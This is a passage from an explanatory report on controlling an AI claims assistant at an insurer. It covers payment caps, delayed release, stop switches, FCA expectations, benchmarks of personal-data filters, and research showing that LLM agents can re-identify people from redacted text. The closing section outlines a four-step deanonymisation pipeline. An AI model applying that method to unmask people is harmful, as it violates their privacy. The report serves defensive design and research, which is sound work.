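Someone who broke into the rules database could raise an ordinary cap to £50,000. If they changed a signed mandate, the signature would no longer be valid and the payment system would reject the mandate. The signature would also show an auditor which manager had agreed to the limits.

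The law is less clear on what a mandate authorises. *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, points out that a shopper who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month has not specifically authorised any single purchase. UK payment firms generally bear the cost of unauthorised payments, so someone has to decide which payments count as unauthorised. Pinsent Masons suggests that regulators might ask first whether the user authorised the agent to act within certain limits, and then whether each payment stayed within them. Breeden also lists consent to multiple transactions among the main unresolved issues, and the Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should adapt to agents.

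### Delays, reconciliation and a stop switch

With spending limits, the insurer still has to find payments that were within the rules but wrong. To allow time for this, the gateway could hold any payment to a new account for 24 hours and text Joan Pratt at the number already in her file. If she replied that she had not changed banks, the insurer would cancel the payment.

If she missed the message, the money would go out. That is the main difference from sign-off, where a payment stays blocked until someone approves it. Delayed release therefore takes less staff time, but someone has to notice any problem before the deadline.

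The insurer also needs reconciliation, which means comparing the bank's list of payments with the claim files. Software can find duplicates, payments without a claim and amounts that differ from the file, and pass them to an employee. Statistical monitoring can look for less obvious changes in the assistant's behaviour.

Monitoring can also raise false alarms. Freshfields notes that many fraud detectors react to several payments in quick succession, because criminals who take over an account often pay out money this way. An agent may do so legitimately. After a hard frost, hundreds of customers might claim for burst pipes in one morning, and the insurer would want its assistant to make many payments quickly. A £5,000 cap would then delay honest payouts when customers most needed them.

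If monitoring finds a real problem, an employee needs a stop switch. It should cut off payments at the gateway instead of telling the assistant to stop, and it must also freeze any delayed payments. Breeden raises the possibility of similar "kill switches" for financial markets, to limit or halt trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

An employee would probably be too slow to stop an assistant from spending the first day's limit. An assistant that sends £500 every second reaches a £5,000 daily cap in ten seconds. The cap then prevents further losses that day, and the employee has until it resets to press the off switch.

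### How much the insurer could lose

With a daily cap, the insurer can calculate its maximum exposure, meaning how much the assistant could wrongly pay out before anyone finds out. If the cap is £5,000 and the insurer reconciles its payments every two days:

maximum exposure = daily cap × days between reconciliations = £5,000 × 2 = £10,000

Supporters of limits say a major advantage is that the insurer doesn't need to know how often the model makes mistakes or how clever an attacker is. If it can afford to lose the £10,000 at risk, it can let the assistant work. It can halve the exposure by halving the cap or reconciling payments twice as often.

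The calculation depends on details that are easy to get wrong. Suppose the cap resets at midnight, but employees reconcile at noon on Monday and noon on Wednesday. The assistant could wrongly pay £5,000 each on Monday afternoon, Tuesday and Wednesday morning, for a total of £15,000. The insurer can avoid this by reconciling at midnight, or by applying the cap to every 24-hour period instead of each calendar day.

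An insurer that reconciles payments at the end of each working day goes three days between its Friday and Monday checks, so its exposure over a weekend is £15,000 even though it calls the process "daily". If employees find a suspicious payment but take another day to investigate before stopping the assistant, the exposure increases by as much as £5,000.

The formula also assumes that reconciliation finds the problem, but a payout based on a forged invoice would still match the claim file. Suppose the assistant wrongly pays out the full £5,000 every day, and each two-day reconciliation has a 50% chance of discovering this. On average, discovery will take two reconciliations and the insurer will lose £20,000, but it could lose much more.

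A wallet limits spending more reliably if an employee refills it only after reconciling the payments. If it holds £5,000 and nobody checks the payments for a week, the assistant can still spend no more than that. However, honest customers will have to wait once the money runs out.

Instant payments weaken the case for monitoring because they leave less time to act. Breeden notes that the UK's Faster Payments system has provided instant transfers between banks around the clock since 2008. If the insurer could recover 80% of wrong payments, an exposure of £10,000 would cost it £2,000. With instant transfers it may recover almost nothing, so reconciliation will mainly prevent further losses.

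A UK scheme makes payment firms reimburse people tricked into sending money to a fraudster. Freshfields explains that the sending and receiving firms share the cost equally, up to £85,000. But the scheme protects consumers, so the insurer shouldn't count on it.

Delaying release can restore some of the lost time. If the insurer held all payouts for two days and reconciled them before release, employees could cancel any mistaken ones they found. But Joan Pratt would wait two days for her money, possibly longer than she would have waited for an approver.

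### What the FCA expects

The FCA has long said that it will not write rules specific to AI. Firms welcomed this but struggled to apply the existing rules to new uses, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins's summary in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). On 19 October 2026 the FCA responded with *AI in financial services* (2026), a page of examples of good and poor practice drawn from its contact with industry, its supervision and its AI testing programmes. Latham & Watkins lists the page's three main areas as governance and accountability, operational resilience, and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to work towards good outcomes for customers. It expects closer supervision and advises companies to compare each of their AI uses with the examples.

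A second page, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), followed on 24 November. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the system. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) emphasises the same point. Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and which controls they need in real time and under stress.

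For the insurer, real-time control would mean that someone receives an alert when the assistant reaches its cap and can stop it, even at 3 am on a Sunday. To prepare for stress, managers could decide who may raise the cap after a frost, and by how much. They should also make sure the gateway holds payouts if the payment records go offline. Otherwise, the gateway might read the day's total as £0 and allow another £5,000.

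None of the expectations Albu describes requires a person to approve each payment. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reports that the FCA also thinks agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The insurer could therefore defend spending caps, but its managers would need to explain why they chose £5,000 and how they would discover mistakes.

Without sign-off on each payment, it may be harder to hold a particular manager responsible. The UK's senior managers regime makes named executives answer for their parts of a business. The Mills Review found the regime robust when people act as operators, collaborators or consultants, according to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*. It saw a possible gap when people become approvers or observers, because the regulator may struggle to identify who was responsible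 for a result. Keeping an approver therefore doesn't fully solve the problem. The insurer could narrow the gap by having a named manager sign each mandate.

Firms must also prepare for agents that belong to their customers. Albu reports that the FCA wants firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent or made from a wallet that an agent controls. If Joan Pratt's own agent paid her insurance premium, the insurer would need to know what she had allowed the agent to do and who would bear the cost of a mistake.

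### The reply from supporters of sign-off

Supporters of sign-off object that a cap limits the insurer's loss but doesn't ensure that each payment is correct. Suppose a fraudster writes in Joan Pratt's name, and the assistant sends £4,200 to the account ending in 8846. The payment is below every cap, and the account is listed on an open claim, so it also satisfies the mandate. The caps have kept the insurer's loss below £5,000, but Joan Pratt has received nothing and will have to persuade the insurer that it paid the wrong person.

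Caps also don't protect a customer who receives too little. If the assistant misread the invoice and paid £420, no limit would stop it. If the assistant had entered the same wrong amount in the claim file, reconciliation might not help either. An approver who opened the invoice could catch both mistakes.

Supporters of limits can reply that approvers also miss errors and that their time costs money. A simple comparison helps to show where sign-off is worthwhile. It saves the insurer money if:

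cost of a check < chance that the payment is wrong × amount × share of errors caught

Suppose each check costs an insurer £4 in staff time. A £300 payout to a known account has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, so even a perfect approver would save an average of 30p. A £4,200 payout to a new account has a one in 100 chance of being wrong, so an approver who caught half the errors would save an average of £21. With these invented figures, the insurer should rely on limits for the first payment and require sign-off for the second.

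This comparison counts only the insurer's money, so it undervalues sign-off for a customer who urgently needs her money. The chance of error can also rise, because fraudsters will send more small claims once they learn that small payouts go through without an approver. The insurer will then need its daily cap to contain them. For larger payouts, the result depends heavily on how many wrong payments an approver catches.

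## How much personal data privacy filters find and miss

The insurer needs a privacy filter for text, whichever guardrail it relies on for payments. A payment request has separate fields for the amount and the account, so code can check both, but personal data can appear anywhere in a letter and in almost any form. In tests from 2026, filters caught anywhere from under a tenth of the personal data to all of it, depending on the data, the text and the scoring.

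Suppose Joan Pratt's claim began with this letter:

```
Joan Pratt, 22 Alder Close, Leeds
Born 14 March 1961. Phone 0113 496 0172. joan.pratt@example.com

A pipe burst under my kitchen on 3 November. I slipped on the wet boards and broke my wrist. My neighbour Tessa Brook saw the leak.

I paid £4,200 for a new floor in Hartley Oak with my card, 4012 8888 8888 1881. Please repay me at my new bank, account 20413071.

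Joan
```

Nine pieces of text here identify someone directly: two forms of Joan Pratt's name, her address, date of birth, phone number, email address, card number and account number, and her neighbour's name. The broken wrist is a health detail, which the insurer must not send to third parties.

### Finding the data in a letter

The insurer's records show whose claim this is, so the filter can start by searching for "Joan Pratt", then for "Joan" and "Pratt" separately, ignoring capitalization. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) of the staffing company ManpowerGroup call this the known-entity rule. It is exact and takes little computing power, but it can't find Tessa Brook, because the insurer has no record of her.

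Next, the filter uses patterns called regular expressions to look for text with a recognisable shape. One pattern might match eleven digits that start with 0, which would catch the phone number. Another might match a date only when it follows the word "born". The filter would then remove Joan Pratt's date of birth but keep the date of the leak, which the assistant needs to apply her policy.

A pattern for sixteen digits would catch the card number, but also some order numbers. The Luhn formula, a checksum that card numbers follow, helps tell them apart. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10.

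```
card number:      4 0 1 2   8 8 8 8   8 8 8 8   1 8 8 1
after doubling:   8 0 2 2   7 8 7 8   7 8 7 8   2 8 7 1
total:            90, so the number is valid
```

If Joan Pratt had typed a 2 at the end instead of a 1, the total would be 91 and the check would fail. A filter that masked only valid numbers would leave fifteen correct digits in the letter. The check also passes about one in ten random numbers. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) of Cisco flag anything that the text presents as a card number and leave checksums to later software. Flagging these numbers is safer for privacy because a mistyped card number can still be useful to a thief.

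Names have no fixed format, so to find the name Tessa Brook, the filter needs named-entity recognition, in which a trained model uses the surrounding words to classify a phrase as a person, a place or an organisation. Many developers use the open-source library spaCy for this. Presidio, an open-source toolkit that Microsoft developed, combines a spaCy model with patterns and checksums.

The name model might also mistake "Hartley Oak" for a person. Yashwant and colleagues had this problem with "pallet jack", a warehouse tool, because spaCy tagged "jack" as a name. They added a stop-list, which cancels any detected name that contains a listed word. An insurer would need its own list, and including "oak" could make the filter miss a customer called Mr Oak.

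### A model that labels every token

OpenAI released Privacy Filter in April 2026 as a free model small enough to run on a laptop, so a company can mask the personal data in a letter before sending it outside the company. The filter has eight categories, none of which covers health: people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, private dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

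In the model card, OpenAI (2026) explains how the filter works. It labels all the tokens in a text in one pass, using the words on both sides of each. A token can begin an item, sit inside it, end it, or be the whole item. With four positions for each of eight categories, plus a "background" label for everything else, there are 33 possible labels:

8 × 4 + 1 = 33

The model gives each label a score, and a second step called decoding chooses among them. Suppose "Tessa" and "Brook" are one token each, and the model produces these invented probabilities:

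| Token | Begins a name | Ends a name | Whole name | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa | 0.60 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Brook | 0 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

Taking the likeliest label for each token would give a name that begins at "Tessa" and never ends, because a brook is usually a stream. The decoder rules out such sequences and compares the complete ones that remain:

- "Tessa" begins a name and "Brook" ends it: 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24
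- "Tessa" is a whole name and "Brook" is background: 0.25 × 0.55 ≈ 0.14
- Both are background: 0.15 × 0.55 ≈ 0.08

The decoder chooses the first sequence, so the filter masks both words. The real decoder also adds scores for starting, continuing and ending an item. A company can adjust these scores to make the filter mask longer stretches of text, which raises recall, or shorter ones, which raises precision.

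### From findings to placeholders

Many detectors give each finding a confidence score, and the filter ignores findings that score below a threshold set by the company. Suppose a detector gives "Tessa Brook" 0.85 and "Hartley Oak", the name of a floor, 0.45. At a threshold of 0.4, which Yashwant and colleagues used for Presidio, the filter masks both. At 0.6 it correctly leaves the floor's name unmasked, but it would also miss any person's name that scored 0.5.

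Several detectors may mark the same text, so the software has to merge their findings. Yashwant and colleagues sort the findings by starting point, with the longer one first when two start together, and skip any that overlap one already chosen. This correctly picks "Joan Pratt" over "Joan", but it can leave personal data unmasked. If one detector marks "22 Alder Close" and another marks "Alder Close, Leeds", the software keeps only the first, which starts earlier, and "Leeds" stays in the letter. Masking everything that either detector marked would avoid this.

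The filter then replaces each value with a numbered placeholder:

```
PERSON_1, ADDRESS_1
Born BIRTH_DATE_1. Phone PHONE_1. EMAIL_1

A pipe burst under my kitchen on 3 November. I slipped on the wet boards and broke my wrist. My neighbour PERSON_2 saw the leak.

I paid £4,200 for a new floor in Hartley Oak with my card,
CARD_1. Please repay me at my new bank, account ACCOUNT_1.

PERSON_3
```

Replacing names with numbers preserves more meaning than blacking them out, because the neighbour and the customer can still be told apart. But Yashwant and colleagues' software assigns a new number to a first name that appears on its own, so the model might treat the letter's signature as a third person's. The wrist injury remains in the text because none of these steps detects injuries.

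The insurer keeps a table that links each placeholder to its value. When the assistant writes "Dear PERSON_1", software puts the name back, and the payment system does the same with ACCOUNT_1. The model never receives either value. The replacement fails if the model rewrites the placeholder as "Person 1" or drops it. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) measures how well placeholders survive processing by the model in Russian and UK English, using both strict and tolerant software to read them back. It also points out that a single missed name defeats the safeguard.

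Placeholders can make a letter harder for the model to use. *SurrogateShield* (2026) therefore replaces personal data with realistic false values and restores the originals in the reply. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) does something similar and keeps the format of dates, phone numbers and card numbers. It warns that replacing each date independently breaks their order. If the date of the burst pipe changed from November to June and the date of the flooring invoice changed to February, Joan Pratt would seem to have replaced her floor before the leak, and the assistant might report her for fraud. Shifting every date in the file by the same number of days would avoid this.

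### How one test finds everything and another almost nothing

Yashwant and colleagues tested four designs on 100 synthetic résumés. Each résumé contained nine personal values (900 in all), including a referee's name and phone number. The résumés also contained 600 terms that should stay, such as skills and employers. All four designs used the known-entity rule and at least some patterns.

| Design | Values caught | Median time |
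|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 88.9% | 0.2 ms |
| Presidio | 100% | 37.6 ms |
| Presidio for names, patterns for the rest | 100% | 30.2 ms |
| spaCy for names, patterns for the rest | 100% | 13.5 ms |

No design removed any of the 600 terms. The language model that would process the résumés took a median of 9,120 milliseconds to answer, so even Presidio added less than half a percent to the wait, which is too little to justify leaving out name recognition.

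The patterns missed 100 values, all of them referees' names. Recall was 88.9%, but every résumé still leaked a referee's name. The same design would miss Tessa Brook's name in Joan Pratt's letter.

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because all the résumés had the same layout and the 100 referees shared only five names. The researchers had also put "jack" on the stop-list before testing whether "pallet jack" survived. They expect every design to miss some data in messy real text.

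Vats, Agrawal and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow got very different results in *REDACT* (2026). They built a set of 13,427 synthetic records in 25 languages, with 51 types of personal data. They tested five detectors on 1,000 of the records and reported recall separately for the most sensitive data.

| Detector | Recall on the most sensitive data |
|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.42 |
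| Privacy Filter | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 |

Presidio can catch everything in one test and 7% in the other because the tests differ in what they count as personal data. The résumés contained names, contact details and dates of birth labelled "DOB". The most sensitive group in Vats and colleagues' test covers religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, politics, union membership, crime, health and allergies, as well as dates of birth. A toolkit with no detector for religion will miss even explicit mentions of it.

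Yashwant and colleagues also gave Presidio more help with the résumés. They added patterns for American addresses, postcodes and dates of birth, identified each résumé's owner in the software's input, and worked only in English. Their scoring was more lenient too, because they counted a value as caught if it no longer appeared in the text. Vats and colleagues also required the value to be masked as the right type, so they would count a date of birth masked as a phone number as a miss.

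The low figure matters most to the insurer when it writes to third parties. Presidio might remove every name from Joan Pratt's letter but leave in the details about her wrist for the flooring firm to read. Privacy Filter's 0.57 should not reassure the insurer, because Vats and colleagues found that much of it came from broad labels for identity and account numbers. A language model is the better choice for health details, though the 0.77 may overstate its performance. The researchers note that synthetic text often states sensitive facts in distinctive words. For example, "diagnosed with asthma" is easier to catch than "can't lift anything until March".

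The same study also tested detection of partial and disguised personal data. Presidio found 23% of values written out in full but only 2% of partial ones, such as an initial with a surname or the last four digits of an account number. GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial values and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. Both language models did worse on disguised values than on partial ones, but some of the disguised values had already been replaced with "REDACTED", so missing them would do no harm.

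A large model used as a privacy filter usually runs on another company's servers, so the insurer has to send out the data it wants to protect. *SurrogateShield* makes this objection to cloud services for detecting personal data. The objection applies to a filter that screens data before it reaches the main model, but much less to a check on outgoing letters. If the insurer already trusts a provider with Joan Pratt's file, it can let the same provider check the letter to the flooring firm.

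### Messy text

Customer messages are messier than typical test data. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) compares filters on 100 tidy passages and 560 messy ones, with missing punctuation, abbreviations, spelling mistakes or mixed languages. Presidio's overall recall fell from 89% on the tidy passages to 78% on the messy ones.

Presidio still caught every US Social Security number, because its pattern works whatever the surrounding text, but its recall fell from 90% to 70% on card numbers and from 73% to 46% on locations. The figure for locations may be too low, since many of the place names were made up by a computer, such as "Kellieborough". But the scoring was lenient. It counted a partly masked item as caught, so a filter that hid "22 Alder" and left "Close, Leeds" would have passed.

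A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, caught only 54% of card numbers in the messy text, mostly because it labelled others as Social Security numbers. The mislabelling may not matter if the insurer masks both types, but it would if the insurer blocked letters containing card numbers and only logged other findings.

### Why Privacy Filter scores 96% and 54%

OpenAI's main test of Privacy Filter used PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic benchmark in six languages. The filter had 94% precision and 98% recall, for an F1 of 96%. OpenAI also reports an F1 of 97.4% after correcting mistakes in the benchmark's labels. This correction could only raise the score, because it removed false alarms that turned out to be real personal data. OpenAI tried to review the filter's misses in the same way, but did not correct the labels for them because the reviewing model agreed with people only 85% of the time.

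OpenAI's filter had an F1 of only 54% on SPY, a set of synthetic legal questions and medical consultations. After OpenAI trained it further on 1% of SPY's training data, F1 rose to 88%, and with 10% of the data it rose to 96%.

The filter did poorly at first partly because its definition of personal data differed from SPY's. SPY counts only the writer's own data as personal. If Joan Pratt's letter were in SPY, masking Tessa Brook's name would count as a false alarm, although the insurer would want it removed. Further training fitted the filter to SPY's rules, which helps only users who share them. The filter also missed SPY's unusual account numbers at first, and it may miss an insurer's policy and claim numbers too.

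Outside testers report lower scores. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tests the filter on 32 benchmarks. In *GLiNER2-PII*, Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026) compare the filter with their own model on 200 documents from the SPY dataset. The table shows how much F1 depends on the text and the scoring.

| Tester | Text | What counted as correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PII-Masking-300k | Each token | 96.0% |
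| OpenAI | PII-Masking-300k | Each whole item | 92.6% |
| Uppala | AI4Privacy, similar synthetic text | Exact start and end | 85.5% |
| Uppala | Financial documents in English | Exact start and end | 55.4% |
| OpenAI | SPY, before tuning | Each token | 54.5% |
| Uppala | SPY, medical part | Exact start and end | 46.4% |
| Zaratiana and colleagues | SPY, medical part | Exact start and end | 38.6% |
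| OpenAI | SPY, after tuning on a tenth of the data | Each token | 96.2% |

The financial documents are probably closest to an insurer's files. The filter's recall on them was 49%, so it missed about half of what the benchmark counted as personal. Uppala says many of the misses were descriptive details such as an employer's name, which Privacy Filter has no category for. But F1 for account numbers also dropped, from 95.8% on AI4Privacy to 38.9%.

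GLiNER2-PII, which Zaratiana and colleagues built at Fastino Labs, lets a company choose which categories to detect each time it runs the model. It covers 42 types of personal data, including separate ones for card numbers, expiry dates and security codes. On SPY, it caught 72% of the items in legal text and 68% in medical text, compared with 64% and 67% for Privacy Filter. Its precision was about 35%, so nearly two in three flags counted as wrong. Zaratiana and colleagues found that it often mistook ordinary nouns and product names for people's names, which would be a problem for Hartley Oak. SPY's narrow definition probably accounts for some of the other false alarms.

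### When the clue is missing

OpenAI tested how much Privacy Filter depends on context by presenting similar values after a clue ("my home landline number: …"), before one ("… is my home landline number"), and alone.

| Type of data | Recall, clue first | Recall, clue after | Recall, no clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account numbers | 100% | 92% | 80% |
| Phone numbers | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Dates | 89% | 50% | 22% |
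| Addresses | 41% | 37% | 21% |
| All types | 86% | 71% | 58% |

A person would also struggle to identify a bare string of digits, but bare values are common in business files. If an employee copies a column of phone numbers from a spreadsheet into a claim note without its heading, the filter could miss two in three of the numbers. The insurer's software can identify which column each number came from, so it could reduce the problem by adding the heading back before each value.

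Unusual formatting has a similar effect. The filter's recall was 67% when OpenAI spelled out digits as words, as a transcript of a phone call might, and 63% when it added odd spaces. OpenAI also tested messages in which someone says that "marigold" will mean their electricity account number and gives the number much later. The longer the gap, the more often the filter missed the number.

Results for other languages conflict. In OpenAI's own synthetic tests, recall was 86% for Arabic and 89% for Russian. Uppala measured an F1 of 4% on names in Persian, which uses the Arabic script, and 3% in Ukrainian, which uses Cyrillic, like Russian. Uppala's text came from general sources, where many of the names would belong to public figures, whom the filter is supposed to leave alone. This can explain only part of the low scores, because F1 for English on the same benchmark was 40%. An insurer with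 customers who write in Ukrainian should test the filter on their letters before relying on it.

### Comparing filters at the same false-alarm rate

A filter can raise its recall by flagging more text, so a fair comparison must hold false alarms constant. Hsu and Berlin did this with 100,000 real conversations between people and a chatbot. For each detector and category, they chose the lowest threshold that wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of conversations. They then measured recall on two synthetic benchmarks.

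The researchers also wrote detailed definitions of twelve categories and had a language model relabel both benchmarks to match them. The table gives recall on AI4Privacy, first with the new labels and then with the original ones. A dash means the researchers had no comparable category.

| Detector | Card numbers | Phone numbers | Social Security numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Berlin's model | 98% / 96% | 90% / 80% | 92% / 24% |
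| NVIDIA's GLiNER | 69% / 57% | 81% / 74% | 49% / 13% |
| GLiNER2-PII | 57% / 42% | 94% / 89% | – |
| Privacy Filter | – | 95% / 95% | – |

With false alarms this rare, GLiNER2-PII missed more than four in ten texts containing card numbers. Hsu and Berlin's model did best on most categories, though Privacy Filter did better on phone numbers. Their model has 141 million parameters, about a tenth as many as Privacy Filter, and processed nearly ten times as many texts per second. The detection figures only measure whether a detector found a category anywhere in a text, so finding one of two card numbers in a letter would count as a success.

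The third column shows how much measured recall depends on the labels. Changing only the labels lowered the recall of Hsu and Berlin's model on Social Security numbers from 92% to 24%. The original labels include many values that the text gives no reason to recognise, such as the supposed passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", and the new labels leave these out. In a sample of cases where the two sets of labels differ, the judgements of two other language models matched the new labels about 70% of the time. The new labels are therefore probably better, but this is far from certain.

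The acceptable false-alarm rate also depends on message volume. If the insurer processed 100,000 messages a month, a limit of 0.1% would allow up to 100 false alarms in each category, or 1,200 across twelve categories. That many would be easy to manage if the filter only masked a number each time, but they could keep an employee busy if each one blocked a letter.

### What people think should go

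Even careful readers disagree about what is private. In *REDACTIONBENCH*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) divide the personal data in 200 documents into mandatory items, such as passwords, which must always be removed, and contextual items, which may be harmless or private depending on who will read the document. Most of the documents are based on real ones, and the researchers checked every label by hand.

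Their measure, the R-Score, gives credit for covering mandatory items and takes off points for masking harmless text. It ignores contextual items unless a filter masks them untidily, for example by covering half a word:

R-Score = mandatory items covered / (mandatory items + penalties)

Suppose a document has five mandatory items. A filter covers four of them completely and half of the fifth, but it also masks one harmless phrase, which adds a penalty of one to the denominator. Its score is 4.5 / (5 + 1) = 0.75.

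Privacy Filter scored 0.58, the best GLiNER model 0.47, and large language models with editing tools 0.71 on average. On the 48 documents that people also marked up, the large models scored 0.81 and the people 0.77. The human score is based on the majority decision for each character, so it reflects a group's judgement and is a poor guide to how well one employee would do.

The 85 people in the study masked 89% of the mandatory items but only 48% of the contextual ones, and they left 94% of the harmless text alone. Some masked nearly all of the contextual items and others hardly any, which suggests different ideas about privacy more than carelessness. A filter can't satisfy both groups, so the insurer's managers have to decide what it should mask before anyone can measure its accuracy. For instance, they have to decide whether the flooring firm may see that a neighbour witnessed the leak.

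### Removing too much

Over-redaction, or masking text that should stay, can make a document useless. Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*. They used 1,000 online mathematics lessons, containing 115,620 messages, in which the tutoring company had already masked whatever its Presidio system flagged as personal data. A language model reviewed each mask and replaced any real personal data with invented values, and people checked samples of its work. In about 65% of the masked messages, at least one mask covered something that was not personal data. In one, the system had apparently masked part of the answer to a division problem as a driving licence number.

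The researchers then ran several detectors on the repaired lessons.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.254 | 0.747 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, told which passages were mathematical | 0.888 | 0.764 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, told which passages were mathematical | 0.934 | 0.730 |

Only about one in four of Presidio's flags was correct. The language models found a similar share of the personal data with far fewer false alarms. Telling them which passages were mathematical helped a little, but Gemini's precision was already 0.887 with a basic prompt.

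Most of Presidio's false alarms came from date detection, which flagged 3,386 harmless expressions in lessons that contained three real dates. The published counts imply that switching it off would have raised Presidio's precision to about 60% but missed those three dates. A company can therefore gain a lot by checking its false alarms by category before it buys a more sophisticated filter.

Presidio raised false alarms and also missed names. The tutoring company's system had missed 159 names, and the researchers reproduced the problem with simulated examples. Presidio caught "hey Olivia" but missed "hey olivia" because its name model relies on capital letters. Lowering the threshold to catch such names could add more false alarms without fixing that cause.

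An insurer's files also contain many numbers that aren't personal data. A surveyor's report might include room sizes, part numbers and moisture readings, and a filter that masked them could prevent the assistant from detecting that an invoice charges for too much flooring. Dates are particularly hard to filter, because the filter should mask a date of birth but keep the date of a leak. The sample output in OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter masks a product's launch date, which doesn't identify anyone.

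*ReCoPII* (2026) tests filters on personal details that should be kept in some contexts and masked in others. Detectors that masked everything they found wrongly masked 96% to 99% of the mentions they should have kept, and missed 13% to 14% of those they should have masked. Giving GPT-4o-mini three examples cut the share wrongly masked to 28% but raised the share missed to 24%. Systems trained for the task wrongly masked far fewer mentions, probably under about 10%, although the test had only 238 mentions that should have been kept.

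### How many letters leak

A company's promise to its customers concerns whole documents. If a filter catches eight of the nine identifying items in Joan Pratt's letter, her letter has leaked. Suppose a filter has a recall of 98%, as Privacy Filter does on its best benchmark, and its misses are independent:

chance that a letter leaks nothing = 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.83

chance that it leaks at least one item = 1 − 0.83 ≈ 0.17

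About 17% of letters would leak at least one item of personal data. To reduce that to 1%, the filter would have to catch about 99.9% of items.

A filter's misses are rarely independent. The pattern-only filter in the ManpowerGroup study had a recall of 88.9%. If its misses were random, 65% of résumés would have leaked data. All of them did, because each contained one name of the kind the filter couldn't find. Misses can also be concentrated in a few documents. If a filter missed all nine items in 20 badly scanned letters and none in the other 980, its recall would still be 98%, but only 2% of letters would leak. The insurer should therefore count leaking letters directly and note which types of data leak.

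Even if a filter catches all of 900 independent items, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 900, or 0.33%. At that rate, about 3% of letters with nine items would leak at least one of them. The ManpowerGroup result supports a weaker conclusion because its 100 referees shared only five names.

A second filter helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Adding spaCy to Presidio doesn't help it catch more names, because Presidio already uses a spaCy model by default. In Zafar and Nowaczyk's messy text, both tools caught 95.1% of names and 45.7% of locations. A better combination would be pattern matching for card numbers and a differently trained model for names and addresses.

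The insurer could also train a filter on its own letters. Uppala trained an older open model, XLM-RoBERTa, on 500 labelled financial examples and raised its F1 to 68%, compared with 55% for Privacy Filter without extra training. The same XLM-RoBERTa model reached only 48% on the medical part of SPY, even with all the available training data. OpenAI reports 96% for tuning Privacy Filter on SPY as a whole, but the two tests used different scoring, so the insurer would have to test a trained filter on its own letters to learn which result to expect.

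Some letters don't need a privacy filter. The flooring firm needs only the invoice's number, date and amount to confirm it. The insurer's software could put those three facts into a standard letter, so the assistant would have no chance to mention Joan Pratt's wrist.

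## What can leak after identifiers are removed

Even if the privacy filter removes every name, address and number from Joan Pratt's letter, the remaining words may identify her or reveal an illness she never mentioned, and the assistant may send them to the wrong person.

### Details that single out one person

If Joan Pratt had mentioned her plans for that week, the filtered letter might read:

A pipe burst under my kitchen on 3 November. I slipped on the wet boards and broke my wrist, so I had to cancel my harp recital at the town hall that Saturday.

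PERSON_1
```

Anyone who searched for a cancelled harp recital might find her name on the town hall's website. Even without a website, a few details can narrow the field quickly. Suppose a reader guesses that the writer lives in a city of 800,000 people, where one person in 4,000 plays the harp and one in 200 breaks a wrist each year:

800,000 × 1/4,000 × 1/200 = 1

On these invented figures, and if harpists break their wrists as often as other people, the reader should expect only one person to fit.

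In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could cheaply identify people from posts with identifiers removed, which a patient investigator could always have done by hand. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and personal web addresses, but kept details such as employers and interests. An agent with web search then named 226 of the users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

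The researchers also tried the agent on interviews with 125 scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some details to protect them. They chose the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent named 11, and the researchers judged nine correct, but they had no answer key, so the true number is uncertain. This test is closer to redacted company text because the interviews had been edited to protect real people.

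For larger numbers of people, Lermen and colleagues built a system that works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts personal details from each person's text.
2. Software turns the details into a list of numbers representing their meaning, and finds the 100 most similar candidates.
3. Language models compare the candidates and choose one or none.
4. The system gives its choice a confidence score and drops it if the score is too low.

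Researchers used a system to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The system found 45.1% of the matching accounts with its confidence threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right. Similarity search alone found 4.4%, and an older method based on fixed attributes such as city and employer found 0.1%.

### What the experiments imply for redacted letters

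Every LinkedIn profile in that test had a match. Someone who stole a batch of redacted claims letters would not know which writers had left any trace online, and would name some people wrongly. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the share of names that would be right:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of writers who can be found. Of those writers, the attacker names a share T correctly and a share M wrongly. F is the share of unfindable writers whom the attacker names anyway. If T is 50%, M is 2% and F is 1%, then 82% of the names will be right when one writer in ten can be found, but only 33% when one in 100 can.

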